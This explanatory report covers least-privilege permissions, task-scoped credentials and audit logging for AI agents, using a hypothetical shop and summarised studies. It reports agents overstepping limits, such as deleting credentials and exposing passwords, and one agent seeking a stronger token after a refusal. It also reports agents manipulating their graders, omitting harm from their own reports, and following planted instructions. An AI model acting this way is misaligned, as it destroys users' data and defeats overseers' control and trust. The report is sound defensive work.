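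Giving the models more time to reason made each one more consistent in its own kind of error, so some settled on policies that were too broad and others on policies that were too tight. Splitting the work into two steps worked better. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether each item is justified and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for all the models tested.

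Sometimes there is no single correct set of permissions for an agent to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, had more than one minimal set of permissions, and these sets allow different operations. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Scales that rank permissions by level can hide such differences. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses that programs can call) and one that reaches 355. A count of over-privileged choices is therefore less reliable in a real cloud service than in Yang and colleagues' scenarios, where reviewers had removed the ambiguous cases.

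### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also choose suitable tools but use them on things the user never mentioned. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user authorised and either changes something or reads sensitive data. In their folder-tidying example, three of the four coding products they compared deleted the only copy of the production credentials.

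The researchers accepted a scenario only if it could distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. They wrote scripts for cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour, and the overeager script had to break more rules than the cautious one. An agent also had to be able to complete the task without breaking any rules.

Restraint did not appear to make the products less useful. OpenHands, which had the fewest overeager runs, completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the other three products. The comparison slightly favours OpenHands because the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

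Two of the results need some caution. When a person checked 50 runs, the automatic judge had flagged every overeager run, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all of one type. Spelling out what the user has authorised had an effect of 17.1 percentage points in the hand-picked scenarios, but only 2.6 points when the researchers also varied the files, distractions and wording.

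*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher rate of overeager behaviour, 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Its scenarios adapt to provoke the behaviour, so the figure shows how readily agents can overreach, not how often they do so in ordinary work. In one scenario, a request to move an old database to a new structure led all four agents to expose production passwords.

### Why shares of blame don't add up

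These habits often do little harm when the agent's account has few permissions. An agent that tries to drop a table after every timeout gets an error if its account can only delete rows from the sessions table, but the same agent could delete the orders if it used the cleanup account.

Suppose that 10 of the shop agent's 200 monthly tasks run into a temporary failure. A careless agent responds with a more drastic command 40% of the time, and a careful one 4% of the time. One in 50 of these commands destroys something the shop needs. On the broad account, that costs $100,000. On the narrow account, the worst result is that every customer has to log in again, which costs $1,000. The table shows the expected monthly loss based on these assumed numbers.

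| | Narrow account | Broad account |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | $8 | $800 |
| Careless agent | $80 | $8,000 |

Going from a careful agent on a narrow account to a careless agent on a broad one adds $7,992 a month to the loss. The broad account has no single true share of this increase, because the amount it adds depends on the order of the changes. If the shop broadens the account first, that step adds $792, or 10% of the total. If it switches to the careless agent first, broadening the account adds $7,920, or 99%. In either order, the broad account multiplies the loss by 100 and the careless agent multiplies it by 10.

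The same reasoning applies to the incidents and the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, but readers cannot see this in an incident database that lists one main cause for each event.

An agent's habits matter a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the worst model made over-privileged choices about 25 times as often as the best. A company with hundreds of old accounts can probably change its model sooner than it can review them, and a careful model helps most where accounts have the broadest permissions. But removing a permission can eliminate part of the risk entirely. Even GPT-5.2, which made no over-privileged choices when given both labels and an instruction, used a powerful tool in 2.4% of scenarios after trying all the standard ones.

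The multiplication also assumes that the agent behaves the same way on both accounts, which may be wrong. More commands are refused on a narrow account, and failures led many agents to use more powerful tools. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out errors such as "permission denied", so their results don't show how agents react to a refusal. The PocketOS agent looked for a stronger token after a credential mismatch. If the shop narrows the agent's account but leaves the owner's password in a file nearby, the refusals could make the agent more likely to find and use that password.

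*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. An organization that narrows an account's permissions may therefore need to retest its agent before relying on it.

Agents can also interfere with systems outside their task. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Grades the Agent?* that coding agents can manipulate the software that grades them, and that agents did this unprompted in a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A list of granted permissions therefore does not always cover everything an agent can do.

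## Least privilege when the task keeps changing

An agent's mistakes can do more damage when its account has broad permissions, so a company has good reason to remove the ones the agent doesn't need. Administrators have an established way of doing this for scripts, but it depends on the program doing the same thing every time, which an agent doesn't.

### Narrowing a script's account

An administrator records which permissions the script uses over a period such as 90 days, then removes the others. She can also set an outer limit, called a permissions boundary in Amazon's cloud, that the script's account can't exceed even if a colleague later grants it more permissions.

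At the shop, the record would show the cleanup job reading and deleting rows in the sessions table. But the monthly import uses the same account to drop and rebuild a table (say, the product list). An administrator who watched for only two weeks could miss the import and remove a permission it needs. It is safer to give each job its own account and narrow each account separately, which would leave the cleanup account with only read and delete permissions on the sessions table.

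### Why an agent's role stays broad

An agent's account is harder to narrow. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe has a GitHub token that gives it access to far more tools than it needs to summarise one repository's issues. GitHub offers tokens with narrower permissions, and one with read access to that repository alone would be enough. It would also have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

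An agent with one fixed role needs every permission that any of its tasks requires. If the shop's agent takes over the cleanup, the sales report and the import, its role must let it delete sessions, read every order and drop the product table. It can therefore drop the product table while cleaning up sessions, even if an administrator has removed all the permissions that the three tasks don't use.

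Recording an agent's activity doesn't reliably show which permissions it needs. A 90-day record covers only the tasks that people happened to request. It also includes any permission the agent used without needing it, and agents often pick a more powerful tool than the task requires. An administrator who set permissions from that record would make the unnecessary ones permanent.

The right permissions can even change within one conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue and then summarise the same issue. Only the comment requires write access to the comment box. The company could clear the agent's memory and work out the new permissions from scratch, which is secure but discards useful work. If it keeps the memory, untrusted text that the agent has already read may influence the new permissions.

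*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* estimates how much access a role leaves an agent. It uses 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. In a test on 100 of the tasks, limiting the agent to its department's permissions reduced its total by 27.9% on average, to about 22 points. Further limiting it to the permissions predicted from each task's description brought the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5 points.

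### Separate identities and separate production accounts

Giving each agent its own account is the simplest but weakest remedy. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a narrow role may read or change data its owner never meant it to reach. AWS lists two common mistakes in setting up such a role: giving an agent every available tool, and relying on the agent to judge whether a call is appropriate.

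A separate identity still has to cover all the agent's tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting identity. The shop could also divide the work among three agents with narrower accounts, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions spread across several agents may combine. If the cleanup agent can ask the import agent to rebuild a table, the cleanup agent can in effect drop that table.

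A stronger measure is to keep the live systems in a separate cloud account, for which the agent has no credential. The agent works on a copy, so a command to drop every table destroys only the copy. Replit's separation of development and production databases follows the same idea. The protection fails if somebody leaves a credential for the live systems within the agent's reach, as happened at PocketOS. It also doesn't help with tasks that must be done on the live systems. If the agent is to delete the expired sessions from the real database, it needs access to that database.

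### Credentials that cover one task

For work on live systems, a company can issue a new credential for each task. GitHub lets an application request tokens that expire after an hour and cover only the repositories and permissions it specifies. An assistant would get a read-only token for a summary and one with write access for a build.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) compares a broad token with three versions of a token limited to the task. Five small models worked on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Each model read a document with a planted instruction, for example to delete a file it had only been asked to summarise. To isolate the token's effect, Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and sent exactly the same request to the service with each token, resetting the service to the same starting state before each attempt.

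The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 succeeded and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of all valid decisions led to a harmful action with the broad token, while none did with any of the limited tokens.

The incident rebuilds lack this comparison because the researchers changed the surroundings instead of the permissions. The agent made the same choice each time, so the comparison strongly supports the view that permissions determine the damage. Results differed fourfold between models with the broad token and did not differ with the limited ones. The planted instructions make these cases attacks, but the service refuses any request outside the task, whatever caused it. With the broad token, two more harmful actions occurred when the model had seen no planted text.

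The perfect score is partly due to the experiment's design. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand, and every harmful action lay outside them. For the same reason, the limited tokens blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the permissions are right, but not that a company could get them right for hundreds of tasks. It also doesn't show whether the agents finished their work. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but that count includes cases where the model made no further request.

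### MiniScope and the smallest grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out a task's permissions automatically for services that use OAuth. These services group their operations into scopes, which are the permissions a user sees on the consent screen. MiniScope reads each service's documentation and lists the operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope treats it as the broader of the two.

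The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

**Minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, provided that at least one of them allows each planned call**

A scope's breadth is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total breadth, because services often authorise the same operation in several ways. Google Calendar does this for 24 of its 37 operations.

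MiniScope next asks the user to grant any missing scope. The user can allow it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. The agent never sees the user's real credential. MiniScope checks every call and adds the credential only if the granted scopes cover that call.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and found that it added 1% to 6% to the running time. They also compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes. Three leading models of 2025 found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, although it offered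 only reading.

MiniScope rarely has to block legitimate work, because it can prompt the user for a missing permission, but the user then has to answer those prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. If the user always grants permissions permanently, the prompts soon become rare, but the agent again holds broad standing permissions.

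The agent writes the plan, so its mistakes carry through to the permissions. If it plans to delete the wrong email, the solver still correctly finds the smallest scope for deleting emails, and only the user can notice the error. MiniScope also offers no protection within a scope, so an agent allowed to delete one email can also delete others.

Sometimes the "smallest" grant depends on which risk worries the company most. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient permission covers 286 operations in 10 services but allows changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A rule that counts operations, as MiniScope's does, would pick the first. A company worried about accidental deletion would prefer the read-only permission, though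 one worried about leaks might not. The paper notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to make such choices and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

### Progent and checks on each call

A permission to delete rows doesn't specify which rows. To limit that choice, a company has to check the arguments of each call, which are the details the agent fills in, such as a table name or an email address. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers restrict the list of tools but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

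*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check between the agent and its tools. Its policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool when the tool's arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, but no language model takes part in deciding whether a call is allowed.

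In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. These widen the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model limits posting to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
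4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A solver decides whether a change widens or narrows the policy by trying to prove that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. If it can't prove this, the change needs approval, even if the language model has misunderstood the task or followed a planted instruction.

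Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. A simulated user approved every request to widen permissions in these tests, so a careful user should stop more attacks. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though slightly fewer with some models. A simpler defence that removed whole tools without checking their arguments blocked more legitimate work and stopped fewer attacks.

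These percentages probably overstate how well Progent defends against honest mistakes. A planted instruction usually calls for something unrelated to the user's task, so a policy written from the task excludes it. But a mistaken action can closely resemble the right one. If the shop's request is ambiguous about which table to clean, the model that writes the policy may choose the same wrong table as the agent.

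*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies the check to coding agents that divide a repair among helpers. Its system, CapScope, sets the overall limit from the user's request and the names of the project's files before any agent reads the contents. Each helper gets only the permissions it needs within that limit, so the one that runs the tests can't edit the code. With CapScope, planted instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other arrangements. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the others.

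CapScope can't control what an allowed command does internally. A command that runs a project's tests also runs the project's code. In the rebuilt Replit case, "make test" wiped the live records, so a rule that allowed the command would not have prevented the loss.

### The cleanup account under each remedy

The effect on the shop depends on which harmful actions remain possible. The table shows how three of these actions contribute to the expected-loss sum for an agent that does the cleanup, the sales report and the import.

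| Remedy | Dropping the product table | Deleting orders | Deleting sessions still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the agent uses the owner's role | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The agent has its own account for its three tasks | Remains | Gone | Remains |
| The agent works only in a separate development account | Gone | Gone | Gone, but so is the live cleanup |
| Each task has its own credential | Remains during imports | Gone | Remains |
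| Rules also check the arguments | Remains during imports | Gone | Gone, if the rule is right |

Where a term is gone, the share stopped is 100%. If one of the agent's 200 monthly tasks is an import, and mistaken attempts to drop the product table are spread evenly over the tasks, separate credentials stop the 99.5% that occur outside the import. The true figure may be lower, because an agent seems more likely to drop a table by mistake during the import, the one task that involves dropping tables.

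The last row requires a rule that allows deletion only in the sessions table and only for rows more than a day old. The shop could enforce this without Progent by storing the deletion as a fixed procedure in the database and giving the agent permission to run it but not change it. The agent would then do little more than schedule the old script, which is sensible for a job that never changes but doesn't help with an unfamiliar one.

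All these entries assume that the agent can't reach another credential or edit the cleanup script.

### Turning a task into permissions

A person or a program has to decide which permissions each task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, the 84.4% reduction left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they required. Those wrongly removed permissions count toward the reduction, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. At the shop, 23% would mean 46 stalled tasks a month, and an engineer who has to fix that many may well give the agent the owner's role back.

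The study's classifier was a small model trained on 500 of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, left out a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings. The study's standard for practical use, set before the experiment, required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten granted permissions are needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

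Better models may not fix this, because some permissions are too coarse. A single permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the small model's unneeded grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so granting it gives too much access even when the model correctly predicts that the task needs it. The study recommends dividing such permissions before improving the classifier further. For an old system like the shop's, somebody would first have to find out which tables are sensitive.

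### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent that can read customer records and post on a public page can leak those records, even if each permission is harmless alone, and a check that looks at one call at a time can miss the leak. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide high-risk tools from an agent until a trusted step, such as confirming a recipient, is complete. They acknowledge that their risk labels don't capture tools that become dangerous in combination, because each tool is rated separately. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting such accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems.

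A company could forbid certain pairs of permissions. The study of the fictional company tested such rules, including a ban on holding both database access and the ability to send web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work required both. When the classifier had already narrowed the permissions, the rules never took effect. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

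Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one half of the forbidden pair, but the agent's role included both halves, so the rule removed one in advance. A rule that applied only when the agent tried to use both would have let those 56 tasks through, but the study didn't test that version.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme that deals with both changing tasks and dangerous combinations. They call it elastic least privilege, because an agent's permissions expand during a task and then shrink back. The scheme is untested, and the numbers in their example are illustrative.

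| Part | Meaning | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can get without a change of policy | Reading and writing in 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it may never do or combine | Deleting repositories, changing administrative settings, or completing a forbidden combination |
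| Lease | How long it may hold an extra permission | Up to 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |
| Budget | What it can spend on extra permissions | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

The agent pays by the minute for each permission above its baseline. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The scheme multiplies the total weight by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

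**Multiplier = 1 / (1 − proximity to the forbidden combination)**

The combination in the example has three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. Proximity is the fraction of these that the session already has. With one property, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3. Adding the third would mean dividing by zero, and the system refuses to add it however much budget remains.

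Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. It can already read issues there, which anyone may write, so it has one property. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second property, which also raises the rate for reading, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Holding both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more and gives both back, it uses 93. That total includes an increase for repeated requests, which raises the rate from 12 to 14 units a minute for the last six minutes.

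The surcharge also applies after refused requests and fades over time. It might restrain an agent that responds to every temporary failure by requesting more permissions. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions. The properties stay with the session even after the agent returns a permission, because the agent may retain what it has read. Keeping them blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

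At the shop, the baseline could allow reading the sessions table, the envelope could also allow deleting from it, and the ceiling could forbid dropping tables. Session records are sensitive and a deletion changes the live system, so the multiplier would be 3, and permission to delete would use 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute. An agent that had just read a customer's email would also have the third property, so it would have to do the cleanup in a new session.

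Nobody knows whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by leaving its task unfinished. The ceiling and the budget would still limit the agent in either case, but only if every credential it can reach comes from the system that issues the permissions. The PocketOS agent could have bypassed the scheme completely with the token it found.

The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm the agent can do in that time. An agent can finish a nine-second deletion well within a 20-minute lease. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend putting in the ceiling any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval every time it is used. The cleanup needs permission to delete, so the shop would have to require approval for each deletion.

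## Audit trails when agents share accounts

An agent with permission to delete expired sessions can still delete the wrong sessions, so the shop must be able to find out what happened. Companies do this with an audit trail, a record of which identity did what, to which resource and when.

### What a log line records

AWS CloudTrail logs requests made in a customer's cloud account. One entry in AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* shows a user stopping two virtual machines.

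| Part of the entry | In the example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Nikki, a user in the customer's account |
| Action | StopInstances |
| Resource | Two virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's computing service |
| Time | 21:14:20 UTC on 19 July 2023 |
| Source | The network address 192.0.2.0 |

An entry can also include the details of the request, the type of software that sent it and any error message, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. CloudTrail leaves out request details longer than 100 KB unless the customer has set a higher limit. If one request listed thousands of items to delete, the log might show the deletion but not the list.

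For a fixed script, the five parts in the table are usually enough. Suppose a similar log for the shop's database shows that the cleanup account deleted rows from the sessions table at two in the morning. An engineer can open the script to see which rows it selects, and the repository's history shows who last changed it. The log doesn't have to include the reason for the deletion because the reason is clear from the code.

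### What the log leaves out for an agent

An agent chooses its commands during a session, so the engineer has no script to open. To explain a deletion, she needs to know four more things:

- which agent sent the command, and in which session
- whom the agent was working for
- what task that person had given it
- what the agent had read before it acted

Surapani and colleagues separate the history of authority (who allowed whom to act) from the history of information (which instructions, documents and tool results reached the agent). If an agent deletes rows from the subscriptions table because an old note in the repository calls that table obsolete, the history of authority shows which engineer assigned the task, but the note appears only in the history of information. Without the history of information, the shop might replace the agent but leave the note in place, where it could mislead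 the next agent.

A record of everything the agent read is harder to keep. It may include customers' emails and passwords, so the shop has to restrict who can see it. It also can't show which texts influenced the agent's choice. Because agents sometimes omit harm from their own reports, software outside the agent has to write the record.

Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems that can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

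### Three deletions from one account

Suppose logins become slow one night. The cleanup job runs at 2 a.m. as usual. Maria, the engineer on call, then logs in to the server and deletes more expired sessions by hand, using the password from the script's configuration file. She also asks an agent on the same server to find out why the sessions table has grown. The agent uses the same password and mistakenly deletes rows from the subscriptions table.

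| Time | Account | Source | Action | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:04 | cleanup | shop server | DELETE | sessions |
| 02:11:37 | cleanup | shop server | DELETE | sessions |
| 02:14:09 | cleanup | shop server | DELETE | subscriptions |

These lines don't identify the sender. The first fits the job's schedule, but the second could be a retry by the job or a command from Maria or the agent. The third could be a mistake by Maria, a choice by the agent, or a run of the job after somebody changed its settings. An engineer who investigates may well start with the script, because the account is named after it, and spend hours reading code that had nothing to do with the loss.

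Neither Maria nor the shop can prove whether she deleted the subscriptions. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. A shared password makes such evidence very hard to get.

### Separate identities and a delegation record

Now suppose the job, Maria and the agent each have their own identity. The agent also has a token that names both the agent and Maria. A gateway in front of the database checks each token and writes the log.

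| Time | Who acted | For whom | Session and task | Action and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:04 | Cleanup job | The shop | Nightly run | DELETE, sessions |
| 02:11:37 | Maria | Herself | Manual login | DELETE, sessions |
| 02:14:09 | Diagnosis agent | Maria | Session 4417: find out why the sessions table has grown | DELETE, subscriptions |

The last line shows that the agent deleted data during a task that didn't require any deletion. The engineer can now open the record of session 4417 to see what the agent had read.

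OAuth token exchange can supply the two names. The standard, also called RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation, as Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, explains. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Maria, and the service receiving it can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity:

1. The agent sends an authorization server two tokens, one for Maria as the subject and one for itself as the actor.
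2. The server checks both. If its policy allows, it issues a new token with Maria in the subject field ("sub") and the agent in the actor field ("act").
3. The agent presents the new token to the gateway, which copies both names into the log.

If the agent sends only Maria's token, the result can't be delegation. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have logs that name only the user. The actor field holds only an identity, so the session and task in the table have to come from another source, such as the software that started the agent.

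Cloud logs can already record some of this. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that when a program uses a role's temporary credentials, the log includes its session name. An administrator can also require a "source identity", which preserves the original user's name when the program switches roles. The shop could put the agent's name and session number in the session name, but whoever requests the credentials chooses that name, so the shop shouldn't let the agent do it. Google Cloud's logs have fields for delegation between service accounts.

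Even a log with separate identities can miss an agent that acts through a script. If the agent mistakenly edits the cleanup script's settings, the database log will correctly name the cleanup job as the sender of the resulting deletion. To find the agent, an engineer has to compare the log with the repository's history, which names the agent only if it made the edit under its own identity.

Ganesan's proposed design addresses part of this problem. The component that holds the agent's keys writes a signed record whenever it approves or refuses a request. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who removes a record breaks the chain. An administrator could still stop the component, but this would leave a detectable gap. File edits need no key, so the component has to rely on the software that runs the agent to report them, and it labels those records as reported by that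 software.

### A chain of several agents

Suppose the diagnosis agent hands the deletion to a second agent that specialises in databases. The second agent's token might contain these fields:

```
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "database-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "diagnosis-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent now making the request, and the inner one is the agent that handed over the work. Longer chains have more layers. Jones describes the inner layers as a history trail, but under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and services must not use them in access decisions. The gateway therefore can't refuse the deletion on the grounds that the request came through a diagnosis agent. The chain also doesn't show when each agent handed over the work or what permissions it had, and the standard doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges its token twice should appear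 twice.

The chain may also lose layers over several token exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across exchanges. If one server drops the inner layer, the shop's log will show Maria and the database agent but not the agent that misunderstood the task. The draft defines six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose.

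The IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) describes the same gap in systems where agents call tools or other agents. (The IETF publishes internet standards such as OAuth.) McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there is no consistent way to classify actors, so a log may not show whether "database-agent" is an AI agent or an ordinary service. All three documents are drafts, which the IETF regards as work in progress. Until the IETF agrees on a standard, a company probably gets the most reliable chain by having one authorization server issue all its agents' tokens.

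### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on this problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The paper proposes that access systems should be able to distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it acts for. Logs would connect each action to the agent's own identity and show the data it generated and the outcome. The project would also track where the agent's prompts and input data came from, which the shop's log lacked. One of the three suggested test cases is an agent in a software deployment pipeline.

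The paper leaves the hardest questions open for public comment: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to make logs of its actions and intentions tamper-proof, and how to tie an action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it. Intentions seem especially difficult to record, since an agent's stated reason may be false even if it is logged accurately. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises one response, in which two coalitions asked for durable logs that clearly separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

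In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on these comments to warn against the common practice of giving agents a person's credentials, which "creates accountability gaps", particularly in fields such as finance and health care that depend on non-repudiation. The post recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also warned against other common practices, including using fixed API keys, which don't prove who is using them, and running agents under a developer's own account.

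This advice is general, but it applies directly to the shop's shared password. NIST acknowledges that these are old problems and that the standards it recommends will need to evolve for agents.

The project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, but the notice for the talk still describes the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and offers a summary of the responses. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".) NIST (2026) issued final guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post in the series, was published on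 27 October. The main product promised in the concept paper, a practice guide with worked implementations, has not yet been published.

### What a log can do after a deletion

An agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, and even a perfect log would not have prevented the deletion. A CloudTrail entry gives the time Amazon completed the request, so the action is already over when it is logged. Heavy network traffic or a fault in the service can also delay the entry.

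An alarm tied to the log can limit the damage from a mistake made up of many small actions. Atlassian's faulty script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, or about 38 a minute. If an alarm had stopped it after two minutes, about 800 of those sites would not have been deleted. But the alarm would have had to detect an unusual number of deletions, because each deletion followed a standard workflow.

For a single destructive command, the log mainly helps with recovery. The third line of the shop's log gives the table and the time of the deletion to the second, so an engineer knows which backup to use. But if a faulty script removes a few subscriptions every night and the shop keeps backups for a week, the first losses become permanent unless somebody notices them within that week. A good log can therefore raise the share recovered in the expected-loss sum, though it doesn't stop the first attempt.

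Separate identities also make it easier to prevent a second attempt. The shop can suspend the diagnosis agent without touching the cleanup job. With a shared password, the shop would have to change the password for every job that uses it, or leave the agent's access in place during the investigation. Tokens can complicate this, because the exchange standard doesn't require a server to cancel the new token when somebody revokes the original. If the agent got its token in exchange for Maria's, revoking hers may leave the agent's working until it expires.

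The shop should keep its logs where neither the agent nor the cleanup account can change them. AWS's list of operations that change something includes DeleteTrail, which removes a CloudTrail logging configuration, so an account with that permission could stop the recording of its own actions.

### Two harmless DROP TABLE commands

A log can also reveal a dangerous setup before it causes harm, but only if somebody looks beyond individual events. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team of three developers whose coding agents ran without asking for approval because the prompts interrupted their work. The developers' machines also held credentials that could reach the production database.

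While helping with debugging, two of the agents sent DROP TABLE commands to production systems. Each command targeted a temporary table that the developer had just created and planned to rebuild. A review of the agents' settings, session records and database logs found that the commands matched the intended work and that the company had lost no production data. Under the company's rules, neither command was a security incident.

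An analyst could reasonably close both alerts. But the agents would still have the same credentials and no approval step, and nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from an important one. A new alarm for DROP TABLE wouldn't solve this, because an agent might delete rows or change infrastructure in its next task instead. The paper's title refers to CVE, the public catalogue of flaws in software products. This problem has no entry there because every product involved can be working as designed, so no supplier will issue a patch.

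Salomon and colleagues propose keeping a record of the exposure itself, separate from the alerts, until somebody fixes it or formally accepts the risk. An exposure qualifies if it persists, applies to tasks the company expects, and lets the agent do something with serious consequences. In addition, the action must go beyond what the task allows, lack a necessary check, or be impossible to trace well enough afterwards. The shop's shared cleanup account could qualify for poor traceability alone. For the two DROP TABLE commands, the record would look roughly like this:

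| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope and period | Three developers' agents, for as long as they had production access and no approval step |
| Authorised task | Debugging, with a note on whether it explicitly included changing production tables |
| What the agents could do | Change or drop production tables without an independent check |
| Evidence | Settings, session records, database logs and the two commands |
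| Owners | Named people who must fix the exposure or accept it until a review date |
| Remedy | Read-only access by default, with temporary extra permission and approval for changing tables |
| Proof of closure | A new test of every affected setup |

A quiet period is weak evidence of safety. At the shop's assumed average of one attempt to drop a wrong table every five months, the agent has an 82% chance of getting through one month without an attempt, but only a 30% chance of getting through six. Closing harmless alerts does not change these odds.

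Salomon and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not an estimate of how common such setups are. They work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they don't release the underlying records, which are confidential. They also haven't tested whether these records lead companies to fix more exposures, or fix them faster, than handling alerts alone.
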